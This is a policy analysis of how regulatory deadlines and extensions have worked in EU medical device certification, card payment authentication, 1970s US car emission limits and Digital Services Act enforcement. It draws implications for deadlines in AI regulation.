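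A condition of this kind reduces two of the problems with extensions. It is less unfair to companies that prepared on time, because those that did nothing get no extra time. It also gives companies less reason to do nothing and bet on future leniency. In the hypothetical example with 30 companies, a 60% chance of an extension made violation as cheap as compliance. If the extension covers only companies that have met a milestone, a company that has done nothing still faces the full expected loss of €5 million, however likely the extension is.

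The weakness is that a company may do only what the milestone requires. Suppose filing an application costs €100,000 and the company thinks there is a 70% chance of another extension for those who have filed. Filing and waiting then has an expected cost of €1.6 million, less than the €2 million for full compliance.

The medical device case looks like a mixture of the two. The best figures come from surveys of notified bodies in the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), carried out for the Commission. The application deadline clearly made manufacturers file. Between the end of February and the end of June 2024, the four months around the deadline, the total number of applications rose by 5,793 to 26,497, compared with rises of 2,763 in the previous four months and 2,015 in the next four.

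The surveys count contracts and applications rather than old certificates, so they give only a rough idea of how many manufacturers met all the conditions. Notified bodies had signed 16,395 contracts by the end of August 2024 and 17,729 by the end of October, so the number at the September deadline was between those figures. That would be around four fifths of the number of old certificates, which was about 21,400. But some contracts were for new devices, one contract can cover several certificates, and some manufacturers had chosen to withdraw their products, so the true share could be much higher or lower.

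Notified bodies have been slow to issue certificates. They had issued between 6,978 and 8,900 by the original deadline of May 2024, so their forecast of 7,000 was about right, and keeping that deadline would have taken many devices off the market. By the end of February 2026 they had received 32,898 applications for devices and issued 18,010 certificates. For diagnostics, they had received 3,418 applications and issued 2,318 certificates. Of the device applications, 9,724 were for changes to existing certificates, so the gap is not all backlog. But only about 9,700 of the device certificates were first-time ones, compared with some 20,700 signed contracts.

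### Why more certifiers were not enough

The EU now has 52 notified bodies for devices, up from 36 in January 2023, but the number of certificates issued each year has not risen to match. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) covers the members of the certifiers' association, which issue about four fifths of all certificates. Members had issued 4,873 device certificates by the end of 2023, 9,683 by the end of 2024 and 13,953 by the end of 2025, which is about 4,800 new certificates in 2024 and 4,300 in 2025.

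Manufacturers are responsible for part of the delay. Only 14 of the 52 notified bodies said in early 2026 that more than half of the applications they received were complete. Incomplete files made up 25% of the reasons notified bodies gave for refusing applications, while their own lack of resources made up about 6%. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, a summary of an earlier survey in the same series, reports that 58% of the time needed for a certificate was spent with the manufacturer and 42% with the notified body. Notified bodies supplied these figures and have an interest in blaming their clients. Still, incomplete files are to be expected when a condition rewards manufacturers for filing by a certain date.

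The process is also long regardless of who is at fault. Most notified bodies take 13 to 18 months from signing the contract to issue a new quality system certificate, and about a third take 19 to 24 months when they must also assess the product. A manufacturer that signed in September 2024 could reasonably expect a certificate in 2026.

Extra time did not keep every product on sale, either. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* cites an EY study for the Commission that found more than half of the EU's device companies had cut their product ranges to cope with the rules.

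### From more time to lighter rules

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the medical device rules themselves rather than just extending the deadlines again. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) calls the repeated extensions "only a short-term solution" that could not fix the underlying problems. An evaluation had found that the rules were making devices safer, but at high and often disproportionate cost, and that national authorities and notified bodies applied them differently. The proposal would abolish the five-year limit on certificates and replace full recertification with periodic reviews based on a device's risk. The Commission estimated that the whole package would save more than €3 billion a year.

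The package would also relax the risk classes of some devices and create a faster route for breakthrough products. Much the same changes would apply to diagnostics, which most commentary has missed, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*.

The Commission could make smaller changes on its own authority. In May 2026 it adopted an implementing regulation intended to make notified bodies carry out assessments more consistently, according to I3CGlobal's *EU MDR & IVDR Update*. The larger reform still needs lawmakers' approval. Parliament's health committee has adopted its position (Pharmazeutische Zeitung, *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*), which keeps most of the Commission's text (RAPS, *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción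 Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

If the reform passes, a manufacturer that waited may face a lighter rule than one that met the original deadline. That rewards delay more than an extension does, because the manufacturer avoids some of the cost instead of postponing it. The reform may still be the right policy, since early compliance by some companies doesn't justify keeping a rule that costs too much. But companies under other new laws could conclude that waiting to comply can save them money.

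### Card payments: a promise not to enforce

The second case began with a much smaller change for companies. The EU's revised Payment Services Directive requires strong customer authentication, which means checking a payer's identity with two independent factors from different categories. The categories are something the customer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). An online shopper might meet the requirement by approving the payment with a fingerprint in their bank's phone app, since the phone and the fingerprint each count as a factor.

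The detailed technical standards entered into force in March 2018 and applied from 14 September 2019, as A&O Shearman's *European Banking Authority Publishes Opinion on Strong Customer Authentication Deadline* (2019) sets out. Eighteen months should have been enough for a bank to change its own systems, but an online card payment passes through the shop, the shop's payment company, the card network and the issuing bank, and the check works only if all of them support it. A bank that began refusing unchecked payments on its own would have blocked its customers' purchases at unprepared shops. The law bound banks and payment companies but not shops, and a shop that upgraded early gained little and risked losing customers who gave up at the extra step.

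The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates the national supervisors, could not change a date set in EU law. In June 2019 it said that national authorities could, exceptionally, refrain from enforcing the duty against companies that were moving to compliant systems under an agreed plan. The duty still applied from September, so this was forbearance rather than an extension. The June opinion set no end date, but in October the EBA set one of 31 December 2020 for every country. Banks and payment companies had to report their progress to their national authority using common measures.

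The EBA published the results in its *Report on the data provided by payment service providers on their readiness* (2021). The figures below are medians across countries.

| Measure | June 2020 | Sept 2020 | Dec 2020 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards that could use the check | 62% | 64% | 91% | 98% |
| Customers enrolled | 61% | 53% | 76% | 89% |
| Online shops that supported it | 70% | 74% | 91% | 96% |
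| Noncompliant payments, reported by card issuers | 73% | 63% | 60% | 11% |
| Noncompliant requests, reported by shops' payment companies | 58% | 54% | 41% | 8% |

Most of the preparation took place in the last three months before the deadline, but compliance itself came later. In the final quarter of 2020, 60% of payments in the median country still broke the rule, and four months later 11% did. The figures for cards and shops showed that the extra time had mostly worked, although the violations at the end of December, taken alone, would have suggested that it had failed. The EBA had those figures because it had made reporting a condition of the extra time.

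Exemptions contributed more to the improvement than two-factor checks, which rose only from 16% to 28% of payments in the median country. The rules allow exemptions for small payments, recurring payments and payments that a bank's risk analysis rates as safe. On average, card issuers applied exemptions to 12% of payments in late 2020 and to 35% in April 2021. This was legal, but many payments became compliant without any new check. The EBA also warned that some companies had reported exemptions inaccurately and that cross-border payments distorted the figures for some countries.

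Over the same period, fraud fell from 0.12% of the value of online card payments in June 2020 to 0.06% in April 2021, as measured by card issuers, and from 0.17% to 0.10% as measured by shops' payment companies. The EBA said that the drop coincided with the new checks and may have resulted from them. About half of the fall measured by issuers came before the end of 2020, when most payments were still noncompliant, and the April figure misses fraud that people discovered later. The EBA (2022) also found that remote card payments without strong authentication had five times the fraud rate of those with it by number of payments, and three times the rate by value. Those groups differ in other ways too, so the check probably does not explain all of the gap.

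The final date still left some room for delay. In early 2021 some national authorities considered a gradual start, such as requiring the check for large payments first, according to Banco de España, the Spanish central bank. By April a few countries were still well behind. The UK, which had left the EU, took much longer. Financial IT's *The UK Will Be Ready for SCA From a Compliance Perspective* (2021) describes a plan to step up enforcement from 18 January 2022 and require full compliance by 14 March, two and a half years after the original date. The article summarises *The Long and Winding Road to SCA* (2021) by The Payments Association, an industry group, which found that banks were largely ready by then and that small shops were the main worry.

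### Why one postponement ended and the other led to more

One natural explanation is the design of the extensions. The EBA set conditions, collected regular figures and named one date for everyone, whereas the EU's first two postponements for devices and diagnostics contained no interim steps towards the new rules. Diagnostics allow a rough comparison, since the 2022 extension set only end dates and the 2024 one added application deadlines for manufacturers. Applications grew by about 45 a month in the 22 months to February 2024 and by about 84 a month in the 20 months after June 2024. But the number of notified bodies approved for diagnostics also rose over those years, from around ten to 19, which must account for some of the increase.

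Design explains only part of the difference, though. The 2023 extension for devices had conditions at least as strict as the EBA's, and its interim dates produced a rush of applications, yet certificates remain far behind. The UK also set a single date for card payments but finished more than a year after the EU. For devices, a single date would have been a poor choice because the notified bodies would have faced every application at once, whereas setting dates by risk spread out their work.

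The two cases differ more in who could remove the obstacle. Banks, payment companies and shops could fix their own systems with existing technology. Once banks began refusing payments without the check, each shop had an immediate reason to act, without a regulator opening a case against it. Device makers could not certify themselves. Manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications by October 2022, but fewer than a quarter had led to a certificate, so even many that applied early were going to miss the date. Many companies under the AI Act's high-risk rules, which the EU has also postponed, were likewise waiting for others to write the standards.

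Enforcement would also have hurt different people in the two cases. A refused card payment costs a shop a sale and annoys a customer, who can often pay another way. Taking thousands of certified devices off the market would have hurt patients, as the Commission and Parliament both said. The threat to do so was therefore never very believable, and manufacturers knew it.

### Did companies wait for relief?

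Some of the evidence fits the suspicion that companies delayed because they expected the date to move. Certificates under the old device directives lasted at most five years, so the 17,000 or so due to expire in 2024 were issued in 2019 or later, at least a year and a half after the new regulation became law. Manufacturers had evidently renewed under the old rules while they could. By October 2022 they had filed fewer than half as many new applications as there were old certificates about to expire. Because certification took 13 to 18 months or more, most of the rest were already too late to be certified by May 2024. This is close to Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, in which people build there because they expect the government to protect them later.

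But the same pattern would appear if manufacturers had worked towards the last legal date, or could not find a notified body to certify their devices. Renewing under the old rules was lawful, and in 2019 hardly any notified bodies had approval under the new ones. Lawmakers blamed both notified bodies and manufacturers, especially small companies that found the new rules hard to understand. None of these sources measured what companies expected.

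The interim dates of 2024 are a better test, because a manufacturer confident of further relief could have ignored the application deadline. Applications in the four months around it were about double their previous level. Card issuers behaved similarly, preparing their cards in the last quarter of 2020. Companies in both industries left the work late but seem to have taken a date seriously when missing it meant losing their market and few others would be in the same position.

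Manufacturers' expectation of relief seems a weak explanation for the first device postponement, which followed a pandemic that nobody had planned for. That explanation is more plausible for diagnostics after 2022. Diagnostics manufacturers had already received one extension and then watched device makers get a longer one, though they also had only ten or twelve notified bodies to choose from. The next deadline, 31 December 2027, when high-risk devices lose their old certificates, is a harder test. In February 2026, 22 months earlier, notified bodies had signed more than twice as many contracts as they had issued first-time device certificates.

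## American carmakers and the 1970 Clean Air Act

The closest older parallel to the new rules for frontier AI developers is the regulation of American carmakers in the 1970s. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required a handful of large companies to meet a demanding technical standard. A carmaker that missed it could not legally sell its new cars, a penalty so severe that hardly anyone expected the government to use it. The government postponed the main limits four times. Even so, by the original deadline most new American cars had catalytic converters, which their makers had said were not ready.

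### A deadline meant to force invention

Before 1970, regulators could only set limits that existing technology could meet, so carmakers had little reason to develop anything better. *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979), a history written for the US Transportation Department, describes an early episode in California. In March 1964 the carmakers told the state that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In June the state certified four devices as practical, three of them from outside suppliers. By August the carmakers had found that they could fit their own controls to their 1966 models.

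In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest manufacturers for conspiring to delay emission controls. According to a chronology from MIT OpenCourseWare, the settlement barred them from exchanging unpublished policy on pollution devices and from filing joint statements with the agencies that set emission standards.

Congress turned to technology-forcing in December 1970, setting limits that existing cars could not meet so that the industry would have to invent a way to meet them. From the 1975 model year, emissions of hydrocarbons (unburned fuel, which helps to form smog) and carbon monoxide had to be at least 90% below the 1970 limits. Nitrogen oxides had to fall by 90% from the 1976 model year. The new limits were 0.41 grams per mile for hydrocarbons, 3.4 for carbon monoxide and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides, and a car had to stay within them for 50,000 miles. The new Environmental Protection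 Agency (EPA) tested prototypes before production and certified the models that passed.

The Act also had what one senator called an "escape hatch". The head of the EPA could suspend the limits for one year if four conditions held: a suspension was essential to the public interest, the companies had made all good-faith efforts to meet them, the companies had shown that the technology was not available, and a National Academy of Sciences study had not indicated that it was.

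The most promising technology was the catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust system in which precious metals turn pollutants into harmless gases. Industry had long used converters on other machinery. In 1957 a joint research group of the carmakers had called them the best approach but warned readers not to expect them on cars soon. Leaded petrol ruined converters, so cars fitted with them would need unleaded fuel. By the spring of 1972 carmakers and suppliers had tested about 500 cars with various systems. Only one met both of the 1975 limits, and none had yet covered 50,000 miles.

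### The cost of a wrong refusal

Volvo, International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors (GM) asked for suspensions in March and April 1972. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, refused in May. His staff had adjusted the companies' test results for fuel, wear and replacement parts, and he concluded that they could probably comply. The four American companies sued.

In February 1973 the D.C. Circuit, in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, sent the EPA's refusal to suspend the standards back to the agency. The judges agreed that the EPA could rely on predictions, but found that it had not shown its predictions to be reliable. They also compared the harm from each possible mistake. An unnecessary suspension would make the air slightly dirtier, an effect the Academy had called small because 1974 cars already emitted far less than uncontrolled ones. A wrong refusal could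 leave the EPA having to close the industry. The judges thought that the power to do so "would undoubtedly never be exercised", since about one American job in seven depended on making cars.

George Allen, an EPA official, had drawn the opposite conclusion at the hearings. He said that if the agency refused to suspend the limits and the companies then failed to meet them, it could relax the limits later. If it suspended the limits and the technology turned out to work, it probably couldn't correct the mistake, because companies would already have relied on the decision.

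The court replied that relaxing the limits late would punish the company that had prepared best. It believed that Ford was ahead of GM. If one of the big three could not comply in 1974, the government would probably relax the limits to what that company could manage. Ford would then have equipped its factories for stricter limits than it needed to meet, and its cars would drive worse than its rivals' because the controls of the time reduced performance. The court did not order a suspension, though, and it insisted that the 1976 date was absolute. It thought that allowing a limited exception made it easier to hold firm on the rest.

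The court reasoned soundly about a late change but overestimated how settled the companies' positions were. Ruckelshaus held new hearings in March, and in his April ruling, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), he put GM well ahead. His staff estimated that GM could confidently certify 93% of its sales under the original limits, Ford 55%, American Motors and International Harvester 26%, and Chrysler none.

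Ruckelshaus granted the one-year suspension, mainly because he feared that putting a new part on ten million cars at once could stop assembly lines. Some converter suppliers had warned of the same problem, though they stood to lose from a delay. He also set interim national limits about 50% below the 1974 ones, and stricter limits for California, which bought about a tenth of new cars. The California limits would require converters on every passenger car sold there, so each company would gain experience with them on part of its output. This extension, like the later one for medical devices, required companies to take intermediate steps in exchange for more time.

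Ruckelshaus also had to decide whether Chrysler had acted in good faith. Chrysler spent about a third as much on emission control per dollar of sales as GM and Ford. In September 1972 it had passed over Engelhard, the leading supplier, for one whose converters of the chosen type it had never tested on a car. The choice saved about $5 per car. Ruckelshaus found that Chrysler had sacrificed some technical progress to cut costs, but he accepted its good faith "with serious reservations" because the opposite finding could have forced the company to close in 1975.

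### Congress moves the date

Ford and Chrysler then asked Congress to freeze the 1974 limits for several years. Dexter's account suggests that other carmakers did most to defeat this request. The EPA had certified a Honda engine that met the original 1975 limits without a converter. GM testified that converters were ready and would save enough fuel to cover their price of about $150, because engines would no longer have to run inefficiently to keep emissions down. GM had its own reasons to support converters, since its 1974 cars had the worst fuel economy of any American producer's and it had invested heavily in the technology.

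Congress kept the interim limits but moved the original ones to 1977. More delays followed:

| Decision | Original hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits due | Original nitrogen oxide limit due |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, 1970 | 1975 | 1976 |
| EPA, 1973 | 1976 | 1977 |
| Congress, 1974 | 1977 | 1978 |
| EPA, 1975 | 1978 | 1978 |
| Congress, 1977 | 1980 and 1981 | replaced by a looser limit for 1981 |

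The EPA granted the 1975 suspension because it feared converters might emit dangerous amounts of sulphates, but they turned out not to. That June, the White House's *Press Conference of Frank Zarb* (1975) presented President Gerald Ford's request to keep the current limits until 1981.

The companies said the nitrogen oxide limit was impossible to meet, but by 1976 this was no longer true. Volvo had fitted a car with a three-way converter, which treats all three pollutants at once using an oxygen sensor and electronic control of the fuel mixture. California's regulators announced in June that the car emitted 0.17 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, less than half the original limit, and used less fuel than Volvos sold elsewhere. A GM vice-president had called such a system "a theoretical possibility" the year before. American companies objected that Volvo had used a small four-cylinder engine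 and an expensive fuel-injection system, and that the California test was easier than the federal one.

Congress settled the schedule in the summer of 1977, shortly before the 1978 models went on sale. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, give 1980 as the year the original hydrocarbon limit took effect and 1981 for carbon monoxide, five and six years late. Dexter's table gives 1982 for carbon monoxide. For nitrogen oxides, Congress allowed 1.0 gram per mile from 1981, two and a half times the original limit. The 1990 amendments required a further 60% cut by 1994, to about 0.4 grams, about eighteen years after the first deadline.

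### Whether the deadline worked

No company had to meet the original limits on the original date, but the deadline still changed what they sold. GM put catalytic converters on all its 1975 cars, Chrysler on 75%, Ford on 70% and American Motors on about a third. Compared with the EPA's figures for uncontrolled cars, the interim limits required cuts of about 83% in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, while the original limits required 95% or more. The 1975 cars therefore achieved most of the reduction that Congress had wanted by that year.

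Carmakers probably would not have adopted catalytic converters unprompted. After California certified converters in 1964, the companies met its limits with engine adjustments, and all but Chrysler added an air pump. Only Chrysler's system cost less than the suppliers' devices. Converters later attracted GM because they saved fuel, but those savings arose mainly because strict limits had made the alternatives so wasteful. The National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) credits the 1970 approach with bringing in two-way converters in 1975 and three-way ones in 1981, despite the delays.

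Lee and colleagues discuss a 2002 paper in which the economists David Gerard and Lester Lave compared these limits with a rule from the same period that required cars to protect occupants automatically, for example with airbags. The safety agency could postpone its own rule and made intermittent progress. The EPA could delay its limits by only one year, and any longer delay required an act of Congress. Gerard and Lave concluded that this made the EPA harder for carmakers to fight. Lee and colleagues object that this treats the two technologies as equally ready, when each needed its own long collaboration with suppliers. Both explanations are plausible, and they are hard to separate with only two cases. The limit on the EPA's discretion did at least mean that elected politicians had to decide publicly on every long delay.

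### Whether it paid to be unready

The companies had reason to hold back. *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) models carmakers that know their own costs when the regulator does not. A company may then prefer to look less capable than it is, because the regulator learns from a good test result how much it can demand next.

Yao assumed that the government could commit to enforcing the rule. Kleit's *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations* (1988) drops that assumption. In Kleit's model, a company can improve its product cheaply by investing early or expensively by making last-minute changes. The agency always wants to enforce the standard, but a president who considers the whole economy may be able to overrule it. Such a president will relax the standard if the company has invested so little by the deadline that enforcement would be very costly, but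 will allow enforcement if the company has nearly complied, because the cost is then low. A company that intends to miss the standard therefore misses it by a wide margin.

The company complies only if it thinks the chance that the president will be able to intervene is low enough. In Kleit's examples, the highest chance at which it still complies is 43% to 55% if the government values the future almost as much as the present, and 15% to 20% if the government cares mostly about the present, as it might before an election.

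Chrysler's behaviour fits this model, since it was the furthest from ready and received the same extra year as everyone else. But it gained little over its competitors. It still had to fit converters to three quarters of its 1975 cars. Its preferred alternative, an engine that burned a leaner fuel mixture, reached the market late and in about a third of the planned numbers, and could not meet the 1977 nitrogen oxide limit by itself. GM, which had prepared, was selling converters to American Motors. The industry as a whole gained several years, so being unready benefited the carmakers collectively more than it benefited any one of them.

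None of this proves that Chrysler held back on purpose. It was smaller than GM and Ford, and Ruckelshaus thought a company below a certain size might be unable to fund the research. He also criticised all the carmakers for being slow to pursue other engines, but he did not call that bad faith.

Differences between companies made it harder for carmakers to keep claiming they weren't ready. Kleit found that having many firms makes a rule like this easier to enforce only if their costs differ. In the 1970s a few firms were enough, because GM, Honda and Volvo each had something to gain from showing that a limit was achievable. Engelhard, which wanted to sell catalytic converters, publicly contradicted its own customers in 1972. The 1969 settlement probably helped too, by preventing the carmakers from submitting a common position. The historian Vinsel describes in *Establishing the State of the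 Art* how the EPA used its hearings to produce knowledge about the technology for itself and for others.

### How far the comparison carries

The EPA had the capacity to deal with a handful of carmakers, and everyone knew which of them were behind. In the capacity model, every company in an industry this small would end up in violation only if companies expected relief. They expected it because the only penalty that mattered, refusing to certify their cars, would have hurt workers and suppliers as much as the violator. The interim limits solved much of that problem because most companies could meet them, so the EPA could plausibly refuse to certify a car that did not. Most of the new AI laws rely on fines, which a regulator can impose without shutting a company down, so their deadlines should be easier to enforce.

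Other differences make the AI rules harder to enforce. The EPA could run a car for 50,000 miles and compare its emissions with a numerical limit in the law. When Volvo's car passed, its rivals could dispute the test but could hardly keep claiming that the limit was impossible to meet. A duty to assess and reduce the risks of an AI model has no such limit, so one developer's success is weaker evidence of what the others could have done.

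Cars also need about two years of tooling before production, so the EPA could see from contracts and factories whether a company was preparing. It also tested prototypes before the cars went on sale. An AI developer can write a required document in the last few weeks before a deadline and can often release a model without prior approval. Its regulator learns of a failure later, but the failure may also be much cheaper to correct, which leaves less excuse for an extension.

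Carmakers dealt with one national regulator and with California, which federal law allowed to set stricter emission limits. The EPA used the state as a testing ground for catalytic converters, and the two regulators mostly pushed carmakers toward the same changes. AI developers answer to the EU and to several American states under separate laws, so no single body can postpone the deadlines in all of them in exchange for interim requirements.

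## The Digital Services Act: how fast the European Commission moves

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, is the best guide to how quickly the EU might act against a frontier AI developer. The European Commission itself enforces the strictest part of the DSA, against a few very large companies. It has similar powers over companies that supply general-purpose AI models: it can demand information, make a company's promises binding and impose fines. Under the DSA, the Commission took just over two years to go from its first request for information to its first fine.

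According to *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment* (Jóźwiak, 2025), the EU gave the Commission this role partly because it wanted a strong central enforcer to avoid the fragmentation and inertia of data protection cases under the GDPR. A case against Meta or TikTok therefore does not have to wait for the Irish regulator.

### The steps of a case

The Act's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that reach about 10% of the EU's population each month (Peers, 2026). These duties begin four months after the Commission designates a service. Each company must regularly assess the risks its service creates, such as the sale of illegal goods or harm to children, and take steps to reduce them. The Commission designated the first 19 services in April 2023. By November 2026 there were 28, including ChatGPT, which the Commission had designated as a search engine that August.

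A case usually goes through five steps:

1. **Request for information.** The Commission demands documents or answers from the company.
2. **Formal proceedings.** The Commission opens a case and names the duties it suspects the company of violating.
3. **Preliminary findings.** The Commission sets out the violations it believes it has found. The company can read the file and reply in writing. The Commission cannot find a company noncompliant without this step.
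4. **Commitments or a fine.** The Commission either makes the company's promises binding or decides that it broke the law. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.
5. **Action plan.** A company found in breach must propose a remedy. A board of national regulators has one month to comment, and the Commission has another to decide. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission can impose further penalties that grow until it does.

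Outsiders see little of the early steps of the process because the Commission publishes few legal documents about its methods and sources, according to *The Role of Requests for Information in Governing Digital Platforms* (2025), which examines the case against the social network X.

### From first request to fine

The European Commission's dated list of its DSA actions shows how long each step took in the three cases that have ended in fines.

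| | X | Temu | AliExpress |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request | October 2023 | June 2024 | November 2023 |
| Request to formal proceedings | 2 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Proceedings to preliminary findings | 7 months | 9 months | 15 months |
| Preliminary findings to fine | 17 months | 10 months | 13 months |
| Total | 26 months | 23 months | 32 months |
| Fine | €120 million | €200 million | €550 million |

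At that pace, a company that received its first request in late 2026 could expect a fine between late 2028 and mid-2029.

The X case began quickly and then slowed down. In July 2024, nine months after its first request, the Commission announced its preliminary view that X had broken the law, but it did not fine X until December 2025. The Irish Times' *EU fines Elon Musk’s X €120m for transparency violations* (2025) lists the grounds: misleading blue ticks for "verified" accounts, poor transparency and too little access to data. The same investigation also covered the more contentious question of whether X does enough against illegal content, but the Commission has announced no decision on it three years after opening the case.

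The case against Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, shows how a regulator can check a company's risk assessment from outside. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. A testing organisation bought products on the site for the Commission. A very high share of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys posed a medium or high risk. The Commission fined Temu for underestimating those risks in its 2024 assessment, so an inadequate assessment was enough for a penalty. The case is relevant to AI because developers of the most capable models must also assess their own risks.

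Without such checks, a weak assessment can stand for years. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok, its built-in chatbot, as a risk. Meta's first four reports on Facebook and Instagram identified scam advertisements, but the risk stayed largely the same throughout, according to Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026).

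The fastest case took three and a half months and ended in binding commitments. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, a version of TikTok that rewarded users for watching videos, and warned that it intended to impose interim measures suspending the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later, and its commitments became binding that August. The threat of an immediate suspension put more pressure on TikTok than a distant fine would have.

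Other commitments took much longer. AliExpress, another Chinese marketplace, settled part of its case 15 months after proceedings opened, and TikTok settled a dispute about advertising in December 2025. In November 2026, 31 months after opening its first case against Meta, the European Commission announced in *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA* that Meta would make it easier to report illegal content and contest moderation decisions. Three days after accepting those commitments, the Commission issued its preliminary findings on scam advertisements.

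A fine does not end a case either. The Commission accepted X's action plan seven months after the fine, although the board of national regulators had doubted that some of the measures went far enough. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) notes that AliExpress was fined despite its earlier commitments, partly because they lacked measurable targets and outside checks. The Commission approved Temu's plan in October 2026, and in November it issued preliminary findings on a second violation, doing too little to keep illegal products off the site.

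### What the counts show

The yearly totals look very different depending on which step one counts.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for information | 15 | 50 | 11 | 0 |
| Formal proceedings opened | 1 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Preliminary findings | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Binding commitments | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Fines | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The request count runs to 6 November 2026 and the other rows to 3 December. A request to two services of one company counts twice, while the other rows count each company once per decision. Jóźwiak's total of 14 proceedings by November 2025 is higher than the 12 here because it counts Facebook and Instagram separately.

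The Commission sent 17 of its 76 requests on a single day in January 2024, so a request is a weak sign that a fine will follow. Formal proceedings are a stronger sign. The Commission has opened proceedings against 12 companies and issued preliminary findings against eight of them, and three of the other four cases date only from 2026. It has published no requests in 2026, perhaps because officials were busy finishing older cases.

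As of November 2025, the Commission had imposed no penalties under the Digital Services Act, more than two years after the law's first duties began. It fined X nine days after Jóźwiak published an article asking what was taking so long, and two larger fines followed within eight months. The slow start was due more to the length of the procedure than to a decision to leave violations unpunished.

DSA enforcement also reaches a much larger share of regulated companies than GDPR enforcement does. Of the 19 companies with a service designated before 2026, 12 have faced formal proceedings. In the capacity model, ignoring a rule that covers so few companies is risky, provided that each company expects the regulator to finish its cases. The Commission has been less predictable about when it finishes cases than about whether it opens them.

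### A faster law on competition

The Commission moved faster against Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which bans specific conduct by the companies that control the main digital markets, such as ranking their own services above those of rivals. The duties applied from March 2024, and the Commission opened investigations of both companies that month. It had reached a preliminary view by July, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for non-compliance* (2025), and fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million in April 2025. The fines came 13 months after the investigations opened, compared with 19 to 28 months under the DSA.

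The difference is partly due to the DMA's 12-month target for a decision, which the DSA lacks. The DMA's duties are also more precise. Apple either lets app makers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere or it doesn't, while under the DSA the Commission must argue about whether a platform's risk assessment is good enough.

The Google case shows that neither a target nor a precise rule guarantees speed. The Commission opened its DMA cases against Google in March 2024 too, but did not fine the company until July 2026. According to Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026), the fine was €460 million for favouring Google's own services in search results and €430 million for restricting app developers. Google then had 60 days to end both practices or risk daily penalties. Regulators praised its progress, and The Straits Times' *Google hit with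 $1.3 billion EU fine* (2026) concluded that daily penalties were unlikely.

### Late national coordinators

National authorities enforce the DSA against smaller platforms. Each member state had to appoint a Digital Services Coordinator by 17 February 2024, but several missed the deadline. Some named an authority but gave it no legal power to investigate or fine anyone. In November 2024, the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2024) described national enforcement as still very limited because of these delays.

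The Commission responded with infringement procedures, the cases it can bring against a member state that breaks EU law. It sent the first formal letters in April 2024, two months after the deadline. In May 2025 it referred Czechia, Spain, Cyprus, Poland and Portugal to the EU's Court of Justice. Poland had not designated an authority, and the other four had not given theirs the necessary powers.

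These procedures put less pressure on governments than a fine puts on a company. The Commission must write to a government twice and wait for replies before it can go to court. Because the DSA is a regulation, which applies without national laws to adopt it, the court can normally impose a financial penalty only if the state ignores a first judgment. A government can therefore be years late before it risks losing money. Meanwhile, the companies it should supervise have no regulator to enforce the rules against them.

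### Pressure from Washington

American officials have opposed both laws since early 2025, calling them censorship or a tax on American companies. *How US Officials Are Pressuring Europe Over Its Platform Regulations* (Lima-Strong and Jahangir, 2025) describes a campaign through trade talks, diplomacy and congressional investigations. In July 2026, a group of lawmakers asked President Trump for a Section 301 investigation, the procedure Washington has used to justify tariffs (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*).

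The clearest evidence that this affected timing comes from the X case. The Irish Times' *Brussels stalls probe into Elon Musk’s X amid US trade talks* (2025) cites three officials who said the Commission would miss its summer target and probably decide once the trade talks were clearer. One of them said, "It's all tied up." The newspaper noted that the DSA sets no deadlines, which gave the Commission room to wait. The Commission denied any link.

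Other reporting supports the denial. Newman (2025) found in *EU's X investigation under DSA delayed by procedures, not politics* that officials were worried about getting the procedure right in their first major DSA case. The Irish Times' *How Trump protects Big Tech from Big Brussels* (2025) reports that X contested the findings at length and that officials spent more than a year strengthening a case that was certain to go to court.

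Both explanations are probably true. The Commission took 17 months to go from preliminary findings to a fine for X, compared with ten for Temu and 13 for AliExpress. Even if politics explains the whole difference, it delayed X's fine by four to seven months. The Commission also fined Apple and Meta under the DMA the same month Trump announced his tariffs, and it fined X the day after Vice-President JD Vance attacked the investigation.

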